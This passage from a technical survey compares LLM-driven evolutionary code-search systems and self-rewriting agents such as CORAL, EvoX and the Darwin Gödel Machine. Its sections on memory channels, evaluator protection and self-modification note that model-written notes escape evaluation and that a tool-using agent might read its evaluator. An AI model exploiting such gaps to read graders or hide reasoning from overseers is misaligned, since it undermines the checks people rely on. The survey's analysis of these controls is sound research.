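where n counts all calls so far, n_k counts the calls to model k, and c sets the weight on exploration. After 100 calls, with c = 1, a model that has had 50 of them gets a bonus of 0.43, and one that has had five gets 1.36. A neglected model therefore gets another try even if its average is poor.

The bandit's reward for a candidate with score r is exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1, where b is the higher of the parent's score and the original program's. The reward is zero unless the candidate beats b. The exponential is meant to encourage bold edits by favouring large improvements. One improvement of 2 points gives a reward of 6.39, while two improvements of 1 point give 3.44 in total. But late in a circle-packing run, improvements are hundredths of a point or less, and at that scale the exponential is almost a straight line, so it barely favours larger improvements.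 The evidence that the bandit helps is also weaker than the evidence for the other two changes. Lange and colleagues call its advantage over an even split between models slight in one place and significant in another.

All three changes make the fixed loop more efficient. The bandit's choices shift during a run, but they follow a formula that people chose beforehand, much as FunSearch's temperature did. The similarity judge, however, gives a model a small influence over whether a candidate reaches the evaluator.

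ShinkaEvolve's "meta-scratchpad" gives a model more influence over the search. Every ten generations in the circle-packing run, a model read summaries of recent programs, identified which strategies had succeeded, and wrote up to five recommendations, which the harness added to later prompts.

### ShinkaEvolve's results

When packing 26 circles, ShinkaEvolve reached a sum of radii of 2.63598 within 150 evaluations, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Its best program starts with the circles in a spiral, refines their positions with a numerical optimiser, and sometimes rotates whole rings of circles to escape a local optimum.

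The headline run used OpenEvolve's checking script, which tolerates errors of up to one millionth. AlphaEvolve's exact check would have rejected the arrangement. Shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth made it valid and reduced the total of the radii by 0.00000026, so the result still improves on AlphaEvolve's. When the team used the exact check throughout, the search needed more than the headline run's 150 evaluations and reached a slightly lower total, 2.635978.

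It is also hard to say how much of the paper's "orders of magnitude" reduction in evaluations comes from ShinkaEvolve's design, because the two systems used different models. ShinkaEvolve's run used Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1, while AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models.

The other tests took ShinkaEvolve well beyond geometry:

- On the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, it evolved programs that direct a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, through 30 problems. The best one makes seven calls per problem: three solve it in different styles, three criticise the solutions, and one combines them. It also helped with other models, and with problems from 2025.
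- On ALE-Bench, a set of ten programming contests, it started from solutions by another system, ALE-Agent, and improved them by about 2.3 per cent on average. On one contest the result would have moved from fifth place to second. Most of the changes stayed close to the starting program.
- In the training of language models, it evolved a penalty for "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many small networks and tends to neglect the others. The winning penalty adds a push towards any expert that receives less than 0.1 per cent of the text.

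In the AIME task, candidate programs can call a language model while they run, a possibility that came up in the tool-AI debate. Lange and colleagues allowed this on purpose and capped it at ten calls per problem. The models that wrote the candidates could use this access but not extend it.

In the mixture-of-experts task, each evaluation required training a model with 556 million parameters on about 2 billion tokens (word fragments), so the team ran only about 30 rounds. The score was the negative sum of the model's prediction error and its imbalance, and people chose to weight the two equally. According to Sakana AI's announcement of *ShinkaEvolve*, the new penalty cut wasteful routing by 5.81 per cent and raised performance on other tasks by 1.73 per cent on average. Lange and colleagues caution that the larger models they used to confirm this had a similar design and a limited training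 budget.

### CodeEvolve and PACEvolve

AlphaEvolve offered prompt evolution as an option, and CodeEvolve builds it into the search, evolving prompts along with programs. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) scores a prompt by the best program it has produced. In most rounds, the harness picks a good program and shows the model that program's recent ancestors, so that the model refines the same approach. In the remaining rounds, initially one in five, another model reads a randomly chosen prompt and program and writes a new prompt. If the best score stops rising, a scheduler makes these exploratory rounds more frequent.

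The paper reports that CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. It tied on one and won on four, with a largest margin of about 0.06 per cent and two margins below 0.002 per cent. Its worst loss was about 8 per cent, on an inequality about how strongly a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For each problem, the developers counted the better result from two sets of models. They compared it with AlphaEvolve's reported numbers because they could not run AlphaEvolve.

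The figures for model spend are more informative. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score on 26 circles after about 900 calls, at a cost of about $6. With Gemini 2.5, it needed about 400 calls and $35. An evolutionary loop without CodeEvolve's additions took more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system on that problem. When Assumpção and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with the same Qwen model, the best of three runs reached only 2.616. This suggests that ShinkaEvolve's 150-evaluation result depended heavily on stronger models or careful settings.

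*PACEvolve* changes more about who makes the decisions. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, found that a search that made no early progress rarely recovered. They suspect this happens because the record of past experiments fills up with failures and draws the model back to similar ideas.

Their remedy separates ideas from programs. The model proposes general ideas, such as adding momentum to an optimiser, and a model-based classifier labels each one as new or as a variation on an idea already in the pool. The model is then given the whole pool and picks what to try next. When an idea has too many experiments, a model condenses them into key findings. When the pool is full, the model discards the ideas it considers least promising. The harness keeps a permanent record of the discarded ideas so that the search does not return to them.

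The model does not decide when to give up on a line of work, however. The harness measures each improvement as a share of the remaining distance to a target:

R_t = (s_(t−1) − s_t) / (s_(t−1) − r)

Here s_t is the best score after round t, r is the target, and lower scores are better. With a target of zero, cutting an error from 1 to 0.5 gives R = 0.5, as does cutting it from 0.01 to 0.005. R is zero in a round without improvement. The harness keeps a running average, m_t = βm_(t−1) + (1 − β)R_t. If β is 0.9, ten rounds without progress reduce m to about a third of its value. Once m falls below a threshold, the harness either returns the search to an earlier state and deletes the history since then, or brings in material from a more successful island. Yan and colleagues write that prompting alone cannot get a search out of such a stall.

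That is evidence against giving a model control of the whole search, at least with the models used here. A model that can choose well among ideas may still fail to detect that its search is stuck, which a three-line formula can do.

### Which decisions moved

The table covers what each system allows, including its options.

| Decision | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | CodeEvolve | PACEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
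| The problem | A person | A person | A person | A person |
| The evaluator | A person; a model can add feedback on code quality | A person | A person | A person |
| Which past attempts to read | Sampling rules | Sampling rules | Sampling rules | The model picks from the full pool of ideas |
| The candidate | The model | The model | The model | The model |
| When to test | The harness | The harness; a model can block near-copies | The harness | The harness |
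| What to remember | Archive rules | Archive rules, plus notes by a model | Archive rules, plus prompts by a model | A model condenses and discards, within caps |
| The search rule itself | Fixed | Fixed; a formula shifts calls between models | Fixed; a formula shifts effort to exploration | Fixed; a formula forces a change of direction |
| Access to outside tools | None by default; a person can add web access | A person decides, as in the AIME task | None described | None described |
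| When to stop | A person's limit on iterations | A person's limit on generations or cost | A person's limit on rounds | A person's limit on iterations |

In all four systems, people still choose the problem and write the evaluator. Only tactical decisions have moved from people to the systems, as Drexler's argument predicts. None of the four lets the model rewrite the search procedure, though later systems such as AdaEvolve and EvoX attempt this.

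The replications still weaken the safety argument, whose first premise was that the model keeps no state between calls. ShinkaEvolve's recommendations, CodeEvolve's prompts and PACEvolve's idea pool are all text that the model writes in one call and reads in later ones, and the evaluator never runs that text. The designers added these channels because they help the search, and there is no sign that any model has misused them. But a person checking such a run now has to read this text as well as the programs.

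ShinkaEvolve also tightened some controls. It rejects any edit that touches code outside the marked blocks and prompts the model for another. Its evaluator can return private measurements that are withheld from the search, so a user can track a property without the model optimizing for it.

Lange and colleagues say one limitation is that writing objectives and evaluators requires human expertise, and they propose that language models specify tasks. Sakana AI also describes a future version that would generate its own problems and make preliminary assessments of its solutions, which would change the first two rows of the table.

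### From the design to an actual run

Users often decide whether a system hands the model the decisions that its documentation describes. The released package of Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* differs from the system in the paper. Its prompt evolution is off by default, its similarity threshold is 0.99 instead of 0.95, and its bandit also considers each model's price. The defaults specify no model for the similarity judge or the scratchpad, which appears to leave both off until a user specifies one. Presets can override any of these values, so two people running ShinkaEvolve may leave different decisions to the model.

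OpenEvolve's options allow larger departures from AlphaEvolve. Users can write their own functions to replace its rules for choosing an island, admitting a program to the archive or discarding a program. Each function receives a read-only view, and the database checks its output before acting on it. Such a function could call a language model, which would let the model make the decision without any change to OpenEvolve itself. Web access is even easier to add, and one example in the documentation turns it on by adding a prefix to the model's name.

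Both systems now also accept coding agents in place of an ordinary model. OpenEvolve can send its prompts to Claude Code or GitHub Copilot through their command-line programs, and presents this as a way to avoid needing a separate access key. If these agents keep their usual tools inside the loop, they can test and repair a candidate before submitting it, and might be able to read the evaluator. OpenEvolve's sample configuration for Claude Code sets a token limit and a dollar budget but does not restrict tools. A reader would need to check a particular run's logs to find out whether the agent used any.

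## Experiments comparing fixed loops with search run by an agent

CORAL (April 2026), like AgentDiscover (October 2026), has a coding agent run the search, while people set the problem, the evaluator and the budget. The model makes five of the nine decisions, compared with one in FunSearch.

The developers of both systems also compared them with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and with EvoX, an adaptive loop in which a model rewrites the selection rules when progress stalls. Gwern and Sutton had argued in general terms that handing over such decisions should improve results, and these runs measured the effect.

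### How CORAL works

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts one or more copies of an ordinary coding agent such as Claude Code, gives each its own working copy of the code, and leaves them running for hours. Each agent gets an instruction file with a description of the task and directions to work fully autonomously, without asking for permission. The agent looks at the leaderboard, opens earlier attempts that seem useful, edits the program, and can run it locally to test it. When it is satisfied, it submits the program with a short message about what changed. The harness then runs the evaluator, whose code it keeps hidden from the agent, and returns a score with some feedback.

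The agents' memory is a shared folder with one part for every submitted attempt and its score, one for notes, and one for "skills", which are reusable procedures with any scripts they need. A note from one run explains why moving an operation to a different unit of a processor saved six cycles, why the same trick failed one step later, and what to try next. When several agents are running, they read what the others have left in the folder instead of messaging each other.

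Agents left to themselves tend to keep refining one idea and neglect to take notes, so CORAL interrupts them at set points with prompts that Qu and colleagues call heartbeats. After every submission, CORAL prompts the agent to reflect and write a note. After every ten submissions across all agents, it prompts for a synthesis of the notes so far. After five submissions in a row without improvement, it prompts the agent to try something fundamentally different because it is probably stuck. The agent can change the intervals and add its own prompts, but it cannot delete the reflection or synthesis prompts. As in PACEvolve, a simple counter detects the stall, and the agent only chooses how to respond.

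### What CORAL's experiments measured

The main comparison covered 11 tasks, six in mathematics and five in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions to finish sooner. Every system used Claude Opus 4.6 without web access, and Qu and colleagues averaged scores over four trials. The fixed loops ran for three hours or 100 iterations, whichever took longer, while CORAL got only as much time as the fastest loop took. A single CORAL agent got the best average score on nine tasks and tied for best on the other two.

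The margins were much larger in systems work than in mathematics. On the 26-circle problem, CORAL averaged 2.6360 and EvoX 2.6320, a difference of 0.15 per cent. On transaction scheduling, CORAL scored 4,566 and EvoX 3,984, or about 15 per cent apart. The paper claims new records on eight of the 11 tasks, although only six of the scores beat the earlier best at the precision printed.

The CORAL paper's abstract says that CORAL's improvement rate, the share of evaluations that beat the best score so far, was 3 to 10 times that of the fixed loops, but the introduction says 2.5 times. Compared with the best of the three rival systems on each task, CORAL's rate was 1.3 to 6.3 times as high, with a median of 2.2. The abstract's range is roughly right only for the comparison with OpenEvolve.

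The measure also favors agents because it counts only submissions, and an agent that runs its program locally can discard failures that a fixed loop would have sent to the evaluator. On circle packing, the agents tested every candidate locally before submitting it, and every submission was an improvement. Each submission also took far more work. A typical three-hour run on a mathematical task cost $30 to $60, and CORAL reached its final circle-packing score after 11 submissions, which comes to at most $3 to $5 each. CodeEvolve's run with Gemini 2.5 cost about 9 cents per model call.

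CORAL's most striking result comes from a performance exercise that Anthropic published. The task is to speed up a kernel (a small program that does one heavily repeated computation) on a simulated processor. The score is the number of clock cycles the kernel takes, so lower is better. The starting program needs 147,734 cycles, and the previous best known solution needed 1,363. OpenEvolve reached 2,740 cycles after 363 evaluations. One CORAL agent reached 1,350 after 56 evaluations, and four agents sharing a folder reached 1,103 after 596.

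The fairer comparison is between OpenEvolve and the single agent, since four agents cost three to four times as much as one. The single agent's kernel needed half as many cycles as OpenEvolve's. The four agents improved the record with only 9 per cent of their submissions, compared with 43 per cent for the single agent. They still produced a much better kernel, so a high improvement rate can simply mean that a search stopped early.

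Qu and colleagues also tested parts of the design separately. When the single agent worked without notes and skills, its kernel slowed from 1,350 cycles to 1,601, and its scores on two other tasks fell by 3 to 4 per cent. Four agents with a shared folder beat the best of four separate runs on all three tasks tested, so sharing helped beyond the benefit of extra attempts. The evidence for local testing is weaker. On the kernel task, attempts with local testing set a new record 47 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for all attempts.

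CORAL depends heavily on the model it uses. With MiniMax M2.5, a downloadable model, one agent scored 2.353 on the 26-circle packing problem and four agents scored 2.539. CodeEvolve, a fixed loop, had passed 2.635 for about $6 with a small downloadable model. The budgets and models differ, but the result fits Qu and colleagues' warning that CORAL needs frontier models.

### How AgentDiscover works

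AgentDiscover gives its agent a narrower interface to the search. The agent can query a database of past work, register an idea, submit a candidate, or write a lesson at the end of a session. Between those steps, the agent can write tools and run experiments in its sandbox.

The database is a graph that stores records and the links between them, so a query can trace a program back through its ancestors or find every program that used a given idea. A query for the best candidate under each idea returns the same selection as a MAP-Elites grid with one cell per idea. The agent can use this selection rule, combine it with others, or ignore it. Only query results enter the agent's context, so the agent can find out what has been tried without reading hundreds of old files.

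Before each submission, the agent must name the idea behind the program and predict its score. The server returns the actual score, the distance to the target and the number of submissions left. The database records which earlier programs the agent says it built on and, separately, which ones the session log shows it opened, so a person can check the agent's account of its work.

The largest difference from CORAL is that Farahbakhsh and colleagues replace the agent regularly. They do this because a language model re-reads its whole conversation at every step, which makes long sessions expensive, and because they think an agent becomes anchored to its earlier reasoning. From the fifth submission on, the server notifies the agent when a new session would probably be cheaper. The agent then writes down its lesson and quits, and a new agent starts with an empty context, the same database and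 any tools left behind. In one run, on a task about moving data cheaply between clouds, every improvement came right after such a restart.

An optional meta agent reads the logs between sessions and writes advice on how to search. It cannot see the programs or the evaluator, and it is instructed not to say what to try next. To test it, Farahbakhsh and colleagues took five runs on transaction scheduling and split each at three points into a branch with advice and one without. The next agent beat the previous best within two submissions in 73 per cent of the branches with advice and 33 per cent of those without. After two further rounds, the branch with advice was ahead in 10 of 15 cases, tied in two and behind in three.

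The search agent in that test was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the adviser was a stronger model (the paper names Claude Opus 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another). Some of the benefit may therefore come from the adviser's greater ability rather than from reflecting on the logs.

Running four agents at once brought no clear gain here when spending on the model was equal, although it had helped CORAL a lot. Four agents found good solutions sooner than one, but at about the same cost. CORAL's main multi-agent comparison matched running time instead, so four agents could spend several times as much as one.

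### Contests at equal model spend

Systems that run for the same time or test the same number of candidates can differ greatly in cost. Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore gave four systems, all using Claude Opus 5, the same model budget of $120 to $200 per contest on past contests from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. The problems have no known best solution, and entrants compete to write the program with the highest score. The table shows where each system's program would have placed among the original entrants.

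| Contest | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1st | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC012 | 5th | 9th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC015 | 15th | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| AHC025 | 37th | 21st | 2nd | 1st |
| AHC041 | 10th | 31st | 1st | 1st |

Two further contests, at $100 each, bring AgentDiscover's hypothetical first places to seven. These results are weaker evidence of how it compares with people, because competitors have since improved on the winning programs and a model trained after a contest may have learned from published solutions. When the later entries count, AgentDiscover's places in the five contests range from first to fifth.

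Both objections matter less for the comparison between systems, because all four used the same model. CORAL and AgentDiscover each beat both loops on score in all five contests. If the four systems were equally good and luck decided their order, the two agents would take the top two places in one contest out of six, and in all five contests one time in 7,776. Each entry is a single run, but luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. A consistent disadvantage for the loops, such as unsuitable default settings, could still explain it.

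### The kernel test

Farahbakhsh and colleagues recorded each system's best result on Anthropic's kernel task at five levels of spending. All the systems used Claude Opus 5 at a low reasoning setting. Results are in clock cycles, so lower is better.

| System | $25 | $50 | $75 | $100 | $118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve (fixed) | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,178 | 1,174 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve (fixed) | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,210 | 1,187 | 1,156 |
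| EvoX (adaptive) | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,119 | 1,098 | 1,098 |
| CORAL (agent-run) | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,157 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover (agent-run) | 1,016 | 976 | 973 | 960 | 960 |

AgentDiscover's result after $25 is better than any other system's after $118. But CORAL, the other agent-run system, does worse than EvoX, which is not agent-run, at every level of spending. CORAL also starts behind OpenEvolve, a fixed loop, by nine cycles at $25 and one cycle at $50. By $100 CORAL leads OpenEvolve by 26 cycles and trails AgentDiscover by 188. On this task, the two agent-run systems differ from each other far more than CORAL differs from OpenEvolve.

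Each row is a single run, so differences of a few cycles are not meaningful. AgentDiscover's lead is harder to dismiss, because at $100 it is 138 cycles ahead of EvoX, while the other four systems are all within 89 cycles of one another. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the lead to AgentDiscover's fresh sessions and its cheap access to past work. This explanation is plausible, but they did not rerun the kernel task with either feature removed.

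The low reasoning setting may also have put the loops at a disadvantage. In a loop, the model has only one reply in which to reason about each candidate, whereas an agent can make up for limited reasoning by running the program and trying again.

### The same system in different hands

ShinkaEvolve's developers reported a score of 2.63598 on the 26-circle problem. In Qu and colleagues' comparison it averaged 2.6001, below the record that stood before AlphaEvolve, and AgentDiscover's paper reuses that average. The two results come from different models and budgets, and the first is a best run while the second is an average. Still, a reader who saw only the later papers would think ShinkaEvolve much weaker than its developers reported.

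The agent-run systems have the same problem. In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) reran CORAL from its public code and reported that the results were worse than the original ones. They also ran EvoX with the same model that Qu and colleagues had used.

| System and task | Reported result | Result elsewhere | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, 26 circles | 2.63598 (Lange and colleagues) | 2.6001 (Qu and colleagues) | Models, budget, best run or average |
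| EvoX, 26 circles | 2.6320 (Qu and colleagues) | 2.1064 (Virk and colleagues) | Average of four or one run |
| CORAL, transaction scheduling | 4,566 (Qu and colleagues) | 4,202 (Virk and colleagues) | One agent or four, average or one run |
| OpenEvolve, kernel cycles | 2,740 (Qu and colleagues) | 1,174 (Farahbakhsh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 or Opus 5, budget |

A score of 2.1064 is lower than the 2.167 of a plain 6 × 6 grid. Virk and colleagues write that EvoX did much better with GPT models in small trials, but that they could not afford a full comparison. A single run of all three systems on their 15 tasks cost about $1,700, which explains why so many of these tables are based on one run each.

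The OpenEvolve row is the most relevant to CORAL's headline result. With a newer model, the same kind of loop reached 1,174 cycles instead of 2,740. That difference of 1,566 cycles is about seven times the largest gap between any two systems at $100 in the equal-spend table. The setups may have differed in other ways too, but a fixed loop can clearly do better than 2,740 cycles on this task.

### Testing loops against a very simple rule

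Almost all of these comparisons use OpenEvolve or a related system as the baseline. A simpler baseline would, at each step, ask the model for several altered versions of the best program so far, without islands, a grid or random exploration. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) call this sequential best-of-N in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* and used it to find out which parts of a fixed loop are worth having.

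They started from the simple rule and added OpenEvolve's parts one at a time, then did the same with the tree search from another system, TTT-Discover. This gave 30 harnesses. They ran each harness five times on every combination of three mathematical problems and four models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. For each combination, every harness got the same number of model calls per run, from 160 for the largest model to 1,600 for the two smallest. The study used more than 3.1 million calls.

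To compare a harness with the simple rule, Gupta and colleagues took the best of the harness's five runs on each of the 12 combinations. They then drew five runs of the simple rule from a pool of 30 or 100, took the best of those, and counted which side won more combinations. They repeated the draw 100,000 times. The most successful harness usually built on the current best program but one time in five picked a random earlier one. It won at least seven combinations in 91 per cent of the draws. The complete OpenEvolve recipe did so in 3 per cent, the lowest share of any harness.

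Even the 91 per cent does not show that the winner is better than the simple rule. A harness no better than the rule would do that well with a probability of 0.023, which would normally count as significant. But if 30 harnesses each have a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, one or two probably will. The standard correction multiplies the smallest probability by the number of harnesses tested, which raises it to 0.68.

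This does not prove that all the harnesses are equally good, since a real difference may not show up in five runs. The runs were also short, whereas FunSearch drew about a million samples. Islands may help only when a search runs long enough to get stuck. On the other hand, measuring the budget in calls probably favoured OpenEvolve, because its prompts include more past programs and so each call costs more.

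Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite this study as a reason to let an agent choose the strategy, since no fixed one wins everywhere. Gupta and colleagues got some of that flexibility without an agent. Their best policy started 12 runs with different harnesses, kept the leading five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. That costs as much as five full runs:

12 × ¼ + 5 × ¼ + 2 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 5

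The method that stops weak runs early averaged 85.75 per cent on the combined scale. Five runs of the simple rule averaged 84.35 per cent, and five runs of one randomly chosen harness averaged 82.49 per cent. Early stopping therefore brought a modest gain, and it needs no judgment from the model.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fixed loops in several domains. It warns that people can credit the search method for effects that come from a new system's different prompts or added knowledge of the problem. OpenEvolve's circle-packing prompt supplies such knowledge by hinting at hexagonal patterns.

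None of Gupta and colleagues' harnesses used a coding agent, and their models were much weaker than Claude Opus 5, so the study does not show whether agents are better. It does show that OpenEvolve is a weak baseline. The experiments on CORAL and AgentDiscover did not include the simple rule, which would have been easy to add.

### Autonomy, computation or weak opponents

Weak baselines explain part of the reported gains, especially CORAL's lead over OpenEvolve on the kernel. They do not easily explain the contests, where both agent-run systems beat both loops every time with the same model and the same amount of money. Something about the agents helps, which could be their control of the search or only the extra work they put into each attempt.

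Vesper, from *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), comes closest to separating the two. It keeps a fixed island rule for picking the parent program but replaces the single model reply with a coding agent. The agent edits the chosen parent, runs the edited program, and uses any errors to repair it before the official evaluation. The paper compares Vesper with OpenEvolve on the 26-circle packing problem, giving each system the same models, the same island settings and 40 million tokens.

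Vesper did better, and Ishibashi and colleagues found that developing fewer programs more thoroughly gave better results. Control over the choice of parent and total computation cannot explain this, because the agent did not choose the parent and the token budgets were equal. The difference was how much of the budget went into each attempt. However, Vesper's agents could also look up past attempts in a database, which may also have helped, and the comparison covers only one problem.

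*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent full control of the search within an unusually simple structure. The project, at the chip company NVIDIA, used Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up attention, the central operation in most language models, on NVIDIA processors. The agent could read hardware manuals and existing code, measure what was slowing the program down, and run as many tests as it chose. Over seven days it tried more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions. The final program was up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open program, and up to 3.5 per cent faster than NVIDIA's own library, though in some settings the differences were within measurement noise.

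AVO saved a version only if it was correct and at least as fast as the best so far, so it kept a single line of descent by nearly the same greedy rule as Gupta and colleagues' baseline. Chen and colleagues report that AVO beat the strongest of three earlier evolutionary systems by about 31 per cent. It evidently did not need an elaborate archive to do so, and careful engineering within each step may have been enough. But Chen and colleagues matched the systems by running time, so it is unclear how much more the agent spent on model calls.

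SwarmResearch has the best evidence that having an agent control the search helps in itself. A "Shepherd" agent decides which earlier program each new search agent starts from, and the search agents work on separate branches. They usually start with an empty context, for much the same reason as in AgentDiscover. In the main comparison, SwarmResearch beat or tied EvoX on 13 of 15 tasks, but it had a budget of $50 per task, while EvoX used $23.50 on average.

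In a smaller but more informative test, Virk and colleagues limited the Shepherd to picking the starting program, so that it could not pass on ideas. They gave it 60 attempts by agents using MiniMax M2.5. For comparison, they ran the same agents in five fixed patterns of 60 attempts each, such as three rounds of 20 agents at a time, and counted only the best pattern. Averaged over three runs, the Shepherd did better on four of five tasks. On transaction scheduling it scored 4,049 against 3,775, and on circle packing 2.294 against 2.244.

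The Shepherd ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because MiniMax M2.5 struggled with the job. In the fixed pattern, the weaker model picked its own starting points from a shared history. The test therefore shows that a stronger model picks better starting points than a weaker one, but it doesn't show whether either would beat a good sampling rule. With minimal instructions, the Shepherd kept a few approaches open at first but eventually concentrated its agents on the leading one, and it usually told them which ideas to try. Virk and colleagues had to write detailed rules against both behaviors, which put some human design back into the search.

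On this evidence, more computation per attempt is the best-supported source of the gain. The agent's control over memory and strategy probably adds to it, as CORAL's test without notes and AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL suggest, but how much is unknown. Qu and colleagues say it is hard to isolate whether agents inspect past attempts more effectively than fixed retrieval rules do, and leave the question to future work. A direct test would run the same coding agent twice on the same budget, once with a sampling rule choosing what it reads and builds on, and once with the agent choosing.

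Whether testing and repair bring most of the benefit matters for safety as well as efficiency. If they do, designers can get most of the benefit while leaving selection and memory to the harness. This would preserve more of the fixed loop than CORAL or AgentDiscover does. However, the model would still gain tools and a long working session, so the evaluator would need protection that is unnecessary in a single-reply loop. In Vesper, for example, each agent's working copy starts from a branch that contains the evaluation code.

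## Systems that rewrite their own search procedure

A system can avoid fixed rules by handing the search to an agent, or by keeping the loop and letting its rules change during a run. ShinkaEvolve and PACEvolve take the second approach to a limited extent, using formulas that people chose beforehand. More recent systems let a model write new rules, and some let it edit the program it runs in.

### Changing the rules when a search stalls

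OpenEvolve's first result on the 26-circle problem needed a person to change the settings halfway through. *AdaEvolve* (2026) presents a controller that makes such changes automatically. For each island, it records by what share δ a new program improves on the island's best score (zero if it doesn't), and keeps a running average of the squares:

G_t = ρG_(t−1) + (1 − ρ)δ_t²

The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gains fade. In each round the harness either explores, by picking a random parent and asking for a different approach, or refines a program that scored well. Leaving out a tiny constant, it explores with probability

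I = 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G)

An island therefore explores 70 per cent of the time when it has had no recent gains, and less often when it has. A bandit rule allocates more of the budget to islands with large recent gains. When G is low on every island, the harness can add a new island. It can also prompt a language model with the problem, the evaluator and the failed attempts to get tactics for later prompts.

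The formula for I seems to have little effect late in a run. A 3 per cent gain is large at that stage, yet it would lower I only from 0.70 to 0.68, even with ρ = 0. When the developers replaced this part with a constant exploration rate of 30 per cent, the average circle-packing score fell from 2.629 to 2.591. The score may have fallen because the system explored less, rather than because it lost the adaptive rule.

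The tactics mattered more, as the average without them was 2.521. In one run of the full system, the search stalled at 2.5414, the score of a 5 × 5 grid with a small circle in one gap. The model then suggested using a numerical optimiser, and the next program reached 2.6095. OpenEvolve's user had put much the same advice into the prompt by hand. In these tests, which covered two tasks with three runs per setting, the model's advice was the most useful adaptive part of AdaEvolve.

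*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) uses a model to rewrite the selection rule during the search. The rule is Python code with one function that admits programs to the archive and another that picks the parent, any other programs to show alongside it, and the kind of edit to request. A monitor checks the best score after each window of rounds, usually a tenth of the budget. If the gain in that window falls below a threshold, GPT-5 writes a new rule based on a description of the archive and a record of how earlier rules performed. The harness checks that the new code is valid and switches to it without discarding any programs.

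In one task, the programs had to filter noise from a changing signal without lagging behind it. EvoX began by picking parents at random. After 20 rounds it switched to refining the best program, which didn't help. From round 40 it paired programs that were strong on different objectives, which brought the largest gain. Later it favoured rarely used parents and large changes, and it ended with small refinements. The final score was 34 per cent higher than with random selection throughout.

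Random selection is a good control for EvoX because every EvoX run starts from it. Liu and colleagues compared the two on 14 mathematical and systems tasks with two models, and EvoX had the better average in 26 of the 28 comparisons. However, random selection beat OpenEvolve, which uses a more elaborate rule, in 8 of the 12 systems comparisons. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that OpenEvolve is a weak baseline.

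Most of the rules that EvoX wrote for the signal task were also textbook ones. Comparing EvoX with a harness that moves through a fixed list of such rules whenever progress stalls could test whether it matters that the model writes them. Nothing carries over between tasks, because each run starts again from random selection.

### Rewriting the program around a model

The same methods can search for a better harness. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code writes harnesses as Python programs that control what information is stored, retrieved and shown to another model. Claude Code gets a folder with the code, scores and full records of all earlier harnesses, and chooses which one to build on without a fixed rule. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses. The search changes neither the other model's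 weights nor Claude Code's own harness.

The Darwin Gödel Machine closes this loop. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. In each round:

1. The harness picks a coding agent from the archive, with better odds for agents that score well and have few offspring.
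2. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature.
4. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it can still edit code.

Any version that still works as an editor enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Benchmark scores affect which versions produce offspring and which one is selected at the end. Keeping weak versions helped, since the best agent's lineage included two drops in score.

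In 2025, the system raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, from 20 to 50 per cent after 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of malicious behaviour, but began work on countermeasures for hallucination, in which a model makes false statements.

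The agent could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems changed these rules. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the modification procedure can itself be edited.

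*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites an inner one. The inner agent then works on machine-learning, programming-contest and harness-design tasks, with a fixed sum of money for each. It sees only public scores, while the harness uses scores on private data to determine whether to keep the rewrite.

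Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the harness kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco AI had built by hand over two years. In two further runs, the harness kept two and four rewrites.

The final inner agent uses a bandit algorithm to choose among five styles of solution, and every five steps it tries a different style on its best program. It also reads short summaries instead of its full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two later benchmarks. Shorter prompts make model calls cheaper, so the same budget covers more attempts.

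### Does an improved agent make a better improver?

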